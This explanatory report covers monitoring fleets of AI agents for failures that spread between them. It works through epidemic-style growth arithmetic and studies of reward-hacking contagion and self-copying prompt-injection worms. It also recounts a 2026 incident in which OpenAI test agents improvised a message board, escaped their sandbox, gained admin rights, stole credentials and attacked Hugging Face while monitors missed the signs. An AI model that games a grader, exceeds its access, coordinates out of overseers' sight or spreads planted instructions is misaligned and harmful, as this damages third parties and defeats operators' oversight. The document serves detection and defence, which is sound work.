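# Monitoring AI agent ecosystems for spreading failures in real time

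## How a failure spreads from one AI agent to another

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that runs in a loop with software tools. The model plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans again. Many agents also save notes to reread in a later session. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents in which one agent's output can become another's input. Useful work spreads this way, and so can an error, a bad strategy or a hostile instruction. In real-time monitoring, the operator (the organisation that runs the agents) tries to notice such a spread while it has reached only a few of them.

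*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a connection. This includes direct messages and folders that both agents can write to.

Agents in coding teams have the most obvious links to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Personal assistants are more loosely linked. One employee's assistant might draft a document that a colleague's assistant later summarises, even though nobody designed the two to work together. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few were connecting agents on purpose, but that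 assistants working for different people could still interact through documents, calendars and code. Other agents post on public sites. Moltbook is a social network built for AI agents, and Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, describes stretches of the internet filling up with AI-run accounts that talk to one another. Many different operators run agents on such a site, and each can see only its own agents' internal records.

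### One failure from start to finish

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a small failure that went through all the stages. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and work for about two hours a day. In mid-2025, while four of the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. The invented list was the seed, or starting point, of the failure. Sonnet took the message as an instruction to create a file with the list's name, and left the file empty.

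The file then became a carrier, something that passes a failure from one agent to another. Any agent that came across it was exposed. Adoption followed when the other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list existed and began searching for its contents. On onward transmission, AI Digest notes that agents other than o3 tended to take claims at face value and write them into memory, which meant the claim was stored in more places. Recovery was slow. Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but the search still went on for four days. AI Digest reports that the agents finally gave up, while Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, say a person stepped in to end the search.

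*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in the notation of epidemic models, where an agent session is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. The group, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, was responding to incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI agents coordinated through unauthorised message boards. An affected agent is one in the infected state, even if it has not yet passed anything on. The infection is in the session's context, the text the language model is working from, and the language model itself does not change. An affected agent may correct itself, or the operator may quarantine or reset it. None of these gives lasting immunity, so an agent that opens the same file after a reset can pick up the same failure again.

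Some failures include an instruction to pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as a term for ideas or goals that lead the agents holding them to spread them, sometimes through files that remain after an agent's context is wiped. The invented mailing list contained no such instruction, but it spread because agents who share a workspace read what is in it. A filter that looked only for "pass this on" would have missed it.

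It can also be hard to tell which agents are affected, so an operator has to set a threshold before counting them. *Mind Viruses* used an AI judge to score each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 and counted only a 3 as infection. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) examines an even less clear-cut case, in which small shifts in behaviour pass from model to model and could compound.

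### Contagion, common cause and cascade

Contagion occurs when an agent fails because of something it received from an agent that had already failed. Many agents can also fail in the same way without passing anything to each other, because they share a model, a task or an input. This is called common-cause failure, and AI agents are unusually prone to it. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, 18 of them gave a new code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

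In a cascade, each step merely breaks the next. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney and omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes head office and buys a ticket from the wrong airport. One error caused another, but the booking agent did not pick up a habit of omitting cities, and the damage runs only as far as the chain of tasks does. A contagious failure reproduces itself in each new agent and can branch at every one. (Usage is loose here. Reid and colleagues discuss cascades under the heading "propagation and contagion", and other writers use "cascading failure" for all of it.)

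How an operator should respond depends on whether the failure spread between agents or came from a source they share. Cutting the links between agents can stop contagion, but it does not fix a flaw in a prompt that every agent received.

Real cases mix common causes with contagion. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by using a forbidden cheat. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Further experiments traced the increase to a common cause, a single sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating also spread by contagion. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw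 it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An operator who saw only the total amount of cheating could not have told how much came from the instructions and how much from contagion.

### Why agents that pass their tests can fail together

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, on fresh tasks. These tests measure how often an agent comes up with a bad strategy, but not how often it continues one it is given.

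How often agents start failures is hard to measure. Suppose an agent starts something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would find no failures about 99% of the time. But a fleet of 10,000 agents doing 20 tasks each per day would start at least one failure on about 86% of days, if the failures were independent. Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning and warn that shared prompts and model versions make failures cluster.

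The benchmark RogueHandoff-20 measures the second quantity with 20 scenarios drawn from administrative and technical work, such as software releases, refunds and medical communication. In each, the agent can inspect the situation, take a prohibited action or fix the problem safely. Every model faced each scenario as an ordinary task, as an openly harmful request, and as work in progress. In the work-in-progress version, the model received a record of an earlier agent already heading for the prohibited action, along with the single instruction "Continue". A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals had written these records. A log outside the tested model's control recorded what it did next, and only new harmful actions that it carried out counted.

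| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm on direct harmful requests | Harm after an unsafe trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen row shows little about handovers, since that model obeyed nine in ten harmful requests anyway. The GLM rows are more informative. A tester who saw glm-5.3-flash-ioa score 0% on ordinary work and 10% on harmful requests might reasonably have passed it, but it did harm in 40% of the scenarios it inherited half finished. The harm seems to depend on whether the record contains an action ready to execute. When Wu and colleagues cut the trajectories short, this model did harm in six of the 22 runs where the cut left a complete action in place, and in none of the other 38.

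Wu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They injected the trajectories themselves and tested only a single handover, so the experiment does not show an autonomous outbreak. It also does not establish that seeds are rare, because they ran each model on each scenario only once per condition, and zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

Vaid describes something closer to an outbreak. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These were live agents copying from one another, but they were working on problems that could not be passed honestly.

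How readily agents adopt a failure also depends on the combination of model and carrier. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7, an older model from the same company, copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions and another kind in only 15% to 19%. The cheat it copied more often looked like ordinary testing code. GPT-5.5 copied either kind less than 1% of the time. A model's good score against one carrier is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

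### The arithmetic of growth

Four quantities describe the speed and size of a spread:

- The **reproduction number**, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects.
- The **generation interval** is the time between an agent becoming affected and its affecting another.
- The **doubling time** is how long the number of affected agents takes to double during early growth.
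- **Prevalence** is the share of the population affected at a given moment. Prevalence at detection is that share when the alarm goes off.

In the simplest version of the model by Wu and colleagues, R is the number of agents that an affected agent reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the probability that each one adopts the failure. If it reaches five agents and each has a 40% chance of adopting the failure, R is 2. When R is below 1, the failure eventually stops spreading. A single initial case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) affected agents, including the first, or five when R is 0.8. When R is above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first few affected agents may happen not to pass the failure on.

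R for the same failure can vary with the task. Hu and colleagues, who also set the threshold between growth and decay at 1, passed code along chains of agents after one agent had introduced a cheat. Across all tasks, genuine solutions tended to dilute the cheat. But on tasks that the agents solved honestly at most half the time, it persisted in several chains after the agent that introduced it had left.

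While few agents are affected, nearly everyone they reach is still unaffected, and growth is exponential:

I(t) = I₀ · e^(rt), with r = ln 2 / doubling time

I₀ is the number of agents affected at the start, and I(t) is the number affected after time t. If the number affected in a fleet of 10,000 agents doubles every three hours, r is about 0.23 per hour, and one affected agent becomes 16 after 12 hours and 256 after 24. The three-hour doubling time is an illustrative assumption, and measured speeds vary widely.

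If every generation interval has the same length, the doubling time equals that interval multiplied by ln 2 / ln R. A three-hour doubling time could mean that each agent affects two others after three hours, or an average of 1.1 others after 25 minutes. The growth curves look the same, but in the second case a modest cut in contacts would push R below 1.

Exponential growth cannot last, because affected agents increasingly reach others that are already affected. If all N agents can be affected, mix evenly and do not recover, the number follows an S-shaped curve:

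I(t) = N / (1 + ((N − I₀)/I₀) · e^(−rt))

| Hours since the seed | Exponential formula | S-shaped curve | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 24 | 256 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 1,024 | 929 | 9% |
| 36 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 29% |
| 42 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 62% |
| 48 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 87% |

The curve flattens towards saturation, when most agents that can be affected have been. Resistant models, recovery and patchy contact between agents would all lower the curve or slow its rise. But the two formulas barely differ for the first day, which is when an alarm is most useful. An operator who raises the alarm at hour 24 has 250 agents to repair, compared with about 2,900 at hour 36.

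Research on monitoring AI agent ecosystems for spreading failures is young. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA back the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which took applications until August 2026. *The Science of Agent Networks*, part of the foundation's guidance for applicants, warns that safeguards on individual agents may fail to anticipate system-level risks. The foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* calls cascading failures and collusion "fundamentally population-level phenomena" and asks for ways to detect unsafe behaviour and trace it to its source when overseers can observe only part of what agents do.

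Even with full records, an outbreak is hard to detect early. At hour 12, the example outbreak has reached 16 agents. Suppose another 2% of the fleet, about 200 agents, were failing in the same way for unrelated reasons. Vaid found that rate among agents with no cheating neighbour, but those agents worked on problems that invited cheating, so the rate in ordinary work may well be lower. The outbreak would then raise the total number of failures by 8%, which would look like noise on most days. To pick out the 16 agents, the operator would also need a contact graph, a record of which agents could receive content from which others, and when.

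## The outbreak among OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the alarms it set off

Between May and July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI's training and testing systems left notes for one another on a shared server. The notes grew into an unauthorised message board, which the agents used to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented outbreak among AI agents so far, and one of the incidents that prompted the study by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the outbreak three times before an alert led them to the rest.

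OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based mainly on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

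The agents behind the attack were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to write a working attack on a program with a known flaw. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant them to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package server, which did not keep its users apart, and the outbreak spread through it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

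### What appeared, who saw it and what they decided

| Date in 2026 | Days since first note | Signal | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent's note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | More agents posted notes |
| About 26 May | 14 | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know |
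| 27 June | 46 | A port sweep inside the research network | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | 53–55 | A server outage, then signs of an intruder with administrator rights | Incident responders | They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | 57 | A new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | The board grew for days |
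| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face's public disclosure of an attack | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | 68 | Unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server | Security responders | They began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | 69 | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised | Both companies | They linked the two cases |

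The first note was a fairly harmless request for a file. An agent in a training run could not reach the file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left the request on the package server. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this. Two weeks later, agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using information they had read there. An internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and saw some of the internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

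On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries one network entry point after another. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason, but perhaps the sweep seemed less strange because ExploitGym is a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the evening before the alert, but responders found evidence of that only on 5 July.

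By then the agents' heavy use had knocked out the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the hole that had given them administrator rights and brought up a rebuilt server on 6 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account of the same events, calls the loss of the message board a side effect of this work.

Wiping the server also left one cause in place, because the language model had probably changed, unlike in the model by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board, and later found that training had reinforced the habit of improvising channels. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. An agent made the first entry on a new board 19 hours later, at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues date the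 main board's first message to about 23:00 that day. Both times may well describe the same board, because the agent that founded it had learned to create entries about seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, just over 60 hours after that first entry. Hugging Face noticed much sooner than OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses language models to sort security alerts, and a correlation among several alerts exposed the intrusion. The company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they ran on or who operated them.

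OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the attack had exposed any OpenAI data. The two companies were in touch for three days before either realised that the attacker was OpenAI's own test.

An alert about OpenAI's internal systems finally exposed the outbreak at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents widened their access and obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. The failure had spread to them because they were reusing material that earlier agents had left on the package server, even though most of those earlier agents had stopped running a week before.

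The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The 19 July alert came about 54 days after the internal team's sighting, 22 days after the port-sweep alert, and 13 days after the clean-up.

### How the board grew

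Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The size of the outbreak therefore depends on whether it includes every agent that used the board or only those that attacked someone.

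The doubling time lengthened over this period, so no single value fits these figures. The count rose from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. Over the next three hours the doubling time was nearly six hours, and from then until the end of 13 July it averaged about 29 hours. The early burst is weak evidence that agents recruited one another, because many agents were already searching the same server for a way out of their tasks and found the messages there.

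Much of the later growth came from OpenAI launching more agents. Wijk and colleagues observe that many more agents joined as new batches started on 10 and 11 July, but they do not work out what share of the growth this explains. Their chart includes only agents that used the board at some point, so it does not show how many newcomers never found it. There must have been many, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if the total was only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of it. An operator watching the board's membership would have seen a sharp rise, partly because of the company's own launch schedule.

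The agents that found the board tended to be working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Stuck agents with plenty of budget left looked for another way to pass, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach. In the terms used earlier, a common cause sent agents to the carrier, and the failure then spread by contagion among those that read it.

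The attack itself shows influence between agents more clearly. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face. Then one agent got data out of a Hugging Face server, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds dropped other projects to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Agents that arrived during the attack joined very quickly.

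Even so, few of them seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks or access to the scoring system. An assignment from another agent appeared in 25 cases and a wish to help other agents in 21, and some agents had several labels. The researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail. I would call most of this persuasion only in a broad sense, because the agents already wanted the same thing and found a new way to try for it on the board.

 

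In some cases, one agent simply persuaded another. OpenAI recounts that one agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Coordination was also fairly concentrated. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

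Much of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. They came to believe this after reading ExploitGym's published paper, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The answers they had worked out within hours of the first message would have passed. Agents repeated the belief on the board and passed it to newcomers, much as the agents in the AI Village had passed on the invented mailing list. The attack on Hugging Face was largely a search for clues about the supposed check.

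The growth ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs. They do not know why, but it was not because somebody at OpenAI had detected the growth. The figure of 1,200 is therefore a poor guide to where the outbreak would have levelled off. Another set of agents found the board again after 13 July.

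### Why the signals did not add up

Responders treated each signal as a familiar kind of problem. They handled the port sweep as a network security alert, and the July outage first as a reliability problem and then as a break-in. They closed the security hole, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the machine, which was sensible for a break-in but did not address the fact that agents on separate tasks had learned to find and help one another. OpenAI now accepts that agents' behaviour can fall between the usual categories of safety and security incident.

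Findings also did not spread beyond the teams that made them. At least two groups had found the message board before the July clean-up: the internal team in late May and the responders on 27 June. Yet the leaders in charge of detection and response on 5 July did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Each sighting alone could be mistaken for one odd run, but together they would have shown that agents had been using the same channel for a month, in training as well as in testing, which is a much stronger reason to keep the tests switched off.

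The third gap was in monitoring. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but says they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The filters and automatic reviews that protect customers were also missing, some of them deliberately, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. It does not say whether any monitor covered the training runs in which the first notes appeared.

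The remaining tools, which monitored networks, servers and accounts, detected a port sweep, an overloaded machine and misused credentials, but only well after the agents had started communicating. The contents of the package server would have been a much earlier clue. By 20 July, the part of the server holding the main board had about 20 million entries. Some 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and Wijk and colleagues judged in a first inspection that under 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Even a rough count of what agents were writing there might have drawn attention.

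A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, but none that tried. Some of them could see no way to do it. Claude Opus 5.5 was far more forthcoming in Vaid's experiments. An operator therefore cannot count on agents to report problems unless it has tested that particular model and given it somewhere to report to.

It is harder to judge how much blame the missed signals deserve. OpenAI writes in its shorter account that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report published the same day it writes "could have". Neither document gives the number of similar alerts that responders were handling. If hacking tests set off port-sweep alerts every day, letting one pass is understandable. But on 27 June the responders had gone beyond the alert and found the message board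 itself, and frequent false alarms are a weaker explanation for missing that signal.

### Limits of the two investigations

OpenAI is the only source for who saw what and what they decided. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped the company, but it was investigating itself, and it says its review of the response is still going on. The METR and Redwood researchers could not give an independent account of this, because OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own detection and response. They saw only one transcript from before the clean-up, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

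The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and they state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge considering how the report might affect other companies' willingness to let investigators in.

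The researchers initially had roughly 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board, but some communication took place elsewhere. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as trials. The researchers had to estimate when individual actions took place. Most estimates were accurate to within minutes, but a few may be off by hours.

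There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. The count of 700 attackers comes from this AI classification, so it is less certain than the number of messages. The published number of agents launched is given only as "tens of thousands", so outsiders cannot calculate what share was affected on any given day.

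## How fast failures spread, and how much time that leaves

The OpenAI agents' message board is a poor guide to how fast failures spread, because the company kept launching agents while the board grew. Controlled experiments avoid that complication, but most of them measure time in chat rounds or scheduled turns, which an operator has to convert into hours before setting a deadline for detection.

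### Early simulations

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an early model that handles images as well as text. They planted a harmful image in one agent's memory, then paired the agents at random in each round and had one agent in each pair question the other. In the million-agent simulation, the image had affected nearly all the agents after 27 to 31 rounds.

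Their equation for this follows c, the share of agents carrying the image:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes the image to the agent it questions, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in each round. The first term is halved because an agent asks the questions in only half its chats. If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it falls to zero.

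A larger population gives an operator little extra time, because the number of rounds a failure needs to spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If transmission were certain and agents never recovered, spreading through a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than spreading through a million. But the experiment's conditions were close to ideal for spread, since every agent talked in every round and the researchers had tuned the image to the one model that all the agents used.

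*Prompt Infection* (2024) showed the same kind of spread with text. In most of the scenarios tested, messages that told agents to copy them to other agents worked better than messages without that instruction.

### Spread through shared documents

Documents that people share can connect their personal assistants even if the assistants never exchange a message. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far a self-copying instruction travels this way. The researchers simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant that kept private notes, and scripted which documents people asked their assistants to read or write. One document contained the instruction, and an assistant counted as affected once its notes contained the planted goal.

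The researchers ran 36 such groups twice with each of four models. They also ran each model once in three larger groups, which had 30 assistants, three seed documents and up to 60 time steps.

| Model | Adoption after reading an affected document | Share affected, small groups | Small-group runs reaching a fourth hop | Share affected, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
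| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The larger groups had more seeds and more time, so their shares are not directly comparable with those of the small groups. The longest chains in the larger groups were eight hops long.

Adoption was high for every model, and exposure limited the spread more than adoption did. When an unaffected assistant opened a document, the document contained the instruction 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. In the groups of 30, 90% of the affected assistants, excluding the seeds, had read only one affected document when they became affected.

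Documents also preserved the failure through periods of apparent inactivity, so an operator who sees no new cases for a while cannot assume that the outbreak is over. In one run, a chain stalled for 23 steps and then affected five more assistants. In another, a single document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Including the cases those assistants passed on, the document led to 22 of the run's 30 cases.

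Transmission was very uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% affected no others, while the top 20% of spreaders caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders each wrote the most widely read documents in their run, so agents like these are obvious candidates for closer monitoring.

This unevenness makes the start of an outbreak hard to predict. Assistants affected in the first 15 steps went on to affect 1.66 others on average. If that number varied only by chance from one assistant to the next, about a third of outbreaks that start from a single assistant would die out. With the unevenness measured in these groups, a standard branching calculation gives nearly two thirds. The outbreaks that survive have often reached an assistant that affects many others early on, so they tend to start faster than expected from the average R.

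In the groups of 30, the total number of affected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to how rarely assistants came across affected documents. The size of the groups is probably just as important. The median generation interval was ten steps, which implies a doubling time of about 14 steps at an R of 1.66. But going from three seeds to 30 assistants takes little more than three doublings, and R had fallen below 1 by steps 16 to 30 because so few unaffected assistants were left. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks much like a straight line over such a short run. In a fleet of 10,000, the same R could sustain exponential growth for far longer if documents circulated widely enough.

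These figures come from three runs and only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and one assistant that affected 19 others raised the estimate for Kimi-K2.6. The attack was also carefully tuned. Finding an instruction that spread well took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B assistants and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The main experiments also let assistants contact an outside server that kept the instruction intact. When another model was tested without that server, affected assistants left the instruction out of about a third of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about two thirds at the next two hops. An accidental error would have neither the tuning nor the server, so it would probably spread less readily, although the cheating in Vaid's networks spread without any tuning.

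### Differences between models and the effect of a warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested teams of six coding agents, each of which ran for 30 turns. In each team, one agent started with an idea to promote. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Some agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did. Harmless ideas generally spread better. When the first agent could message only one teammate, the idea seldom spread any further, which suggests that one persistent agent caused much of the spread in these teams.

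The researchers therefore also tested chains of up to ten hops. At each hop, two agents met briefly and then lost their context, so the instruction could survive only in their files. In tests that asked agents to carry out an action, such as running an unknown script, the first agent passed the instruction on 61% of the time. Later agents passed it on 55% of the time if they had saved it in the file they load at the start of every session, and 17% of the time if they had saved it elsewhere.

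The researchers' rule of thumb is that spread becomes exponential when each affected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of transmission per meeting. Each affected agent would need to meet two others if p is 55% and six if p is 17%.

Some ideas changed a great deal as they spread. A message about the rights of AI systems, for example, lost any mention of rights and kept only the invitation to join a chain of minds. Such messages still spread just as well, so an operator who searched only for the original wording would lose track of the outbreak.

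GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding teams, was about as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them, even when researchers planted one in its own files, and warned the other agent.

In the most encouraging result, transmission in the chains stopped after the researchers added a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading patterns of thought to the agents' standing instructions. The warning still worked when they tried to develop new instructions to get past it. Some warned agents even persuaded affected partners to delete the self-spreading instruction.

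Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, found warnings much less effective. They attacked agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. The strictest warning they found in public use forbade agents to change their own configuration on an outsider's instructions. It reduced the attack's success rate across four models from 65% to 37%.

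The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different attacks and Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three attempts on each agent. But operators cannot assume a warning will give near-total immunity without testing it on their own agents against more than one carrier.

### Tests closer to ordinary use

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents became active every few minutes and could post in a forum or message one another. In one test, the attacker sent an agent a message asking it to disclose private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for over 12 minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they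 could take.

The message reached all six agents in the group, but we can infer little from that about how far it would have spread among all 100. Each agent also forwarded the request to just one other, so R could be no higher than 1, and the number of affected agents would have grown linearly even on a much larger platform. The speed is still useful to know, because a person who checked the platform once an hour could have missed the whole episode.

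A false accusation spread further. The attacker got one agent to post it in the forum and nudged a few others to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of whom invented their own evidence. But 108 of those comments came from the agent that had posted the accusation, so the comment count overstates how many agents were involved.

Warnings also spread. After the attacks, one agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. An operator who estimates R from successive tests on one platform could mistake this learning for a weaker attack.

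Papadopoulos and colleagues found it much harder to make anything spread through public posts. On a simulated social site, agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts diluted the message, and reposts never carried it further. The only version that had some success relied partly on conventional malware. They also found several attempts on Moltbook, but no sign that any had been very successful.

### When spread sustains itself

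The 1/p rule is equivalent to requiring R to be above 1, and some channels seem to meet this condition easily. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, gives the example of a forum where every agent reads every post.

On such a forum with 10,000 agents, a failure would grow if p were above about one in 10,000. But the failures on the simulated social site show that p can fall sharply as the audience grows, because agents trust a public post less and have more to read.

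In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins derives similar thresholds for population size, connection density and bandwidth between agents, beyond which coordinated malicious activity sustains itself. Jenkins checked these thresholds in simulations, but they still need testing on deployed fleets.

For a fleet that mixes several models, Wu and colleagues calculate R from a matrix. Each entry is the number of agents of one type that an affected agent of another type will affect before it recovers, and R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

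An average over the whole fleet can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the agents are immune, the other half adopt a failure 40% of the time, and each affected agent reaches four others. If the two halves mix evenly, R is 0.8 and the failure dies out. If the susceptible agents interact only with each other, R among them is 1.6 and the failure can spread.

### What AgentWorm projects

To estimate how many agents a persistent attack could hold, Zhang and colleagues first measured its success in 2,250 trials on five models. A trial succeeded if the agent stored the instruction, ran it after a restart and passed it on. The success rate was 40% for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 84% for Minimax-M2.5. They then put these rates into a model of 40,000 connected agents, in which a cleaned agent can be affected again. The share of agents affected settles at:

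1 − γc/βc, with βc = ln(1 + k·ASR) and γc = −ln(1 − γ)

Here k is the number of contacts per interaction cycle, ASR is the chance that a contact succeeds, and γ is the share of affected agents that the operator cleans in each cycle. The logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates.

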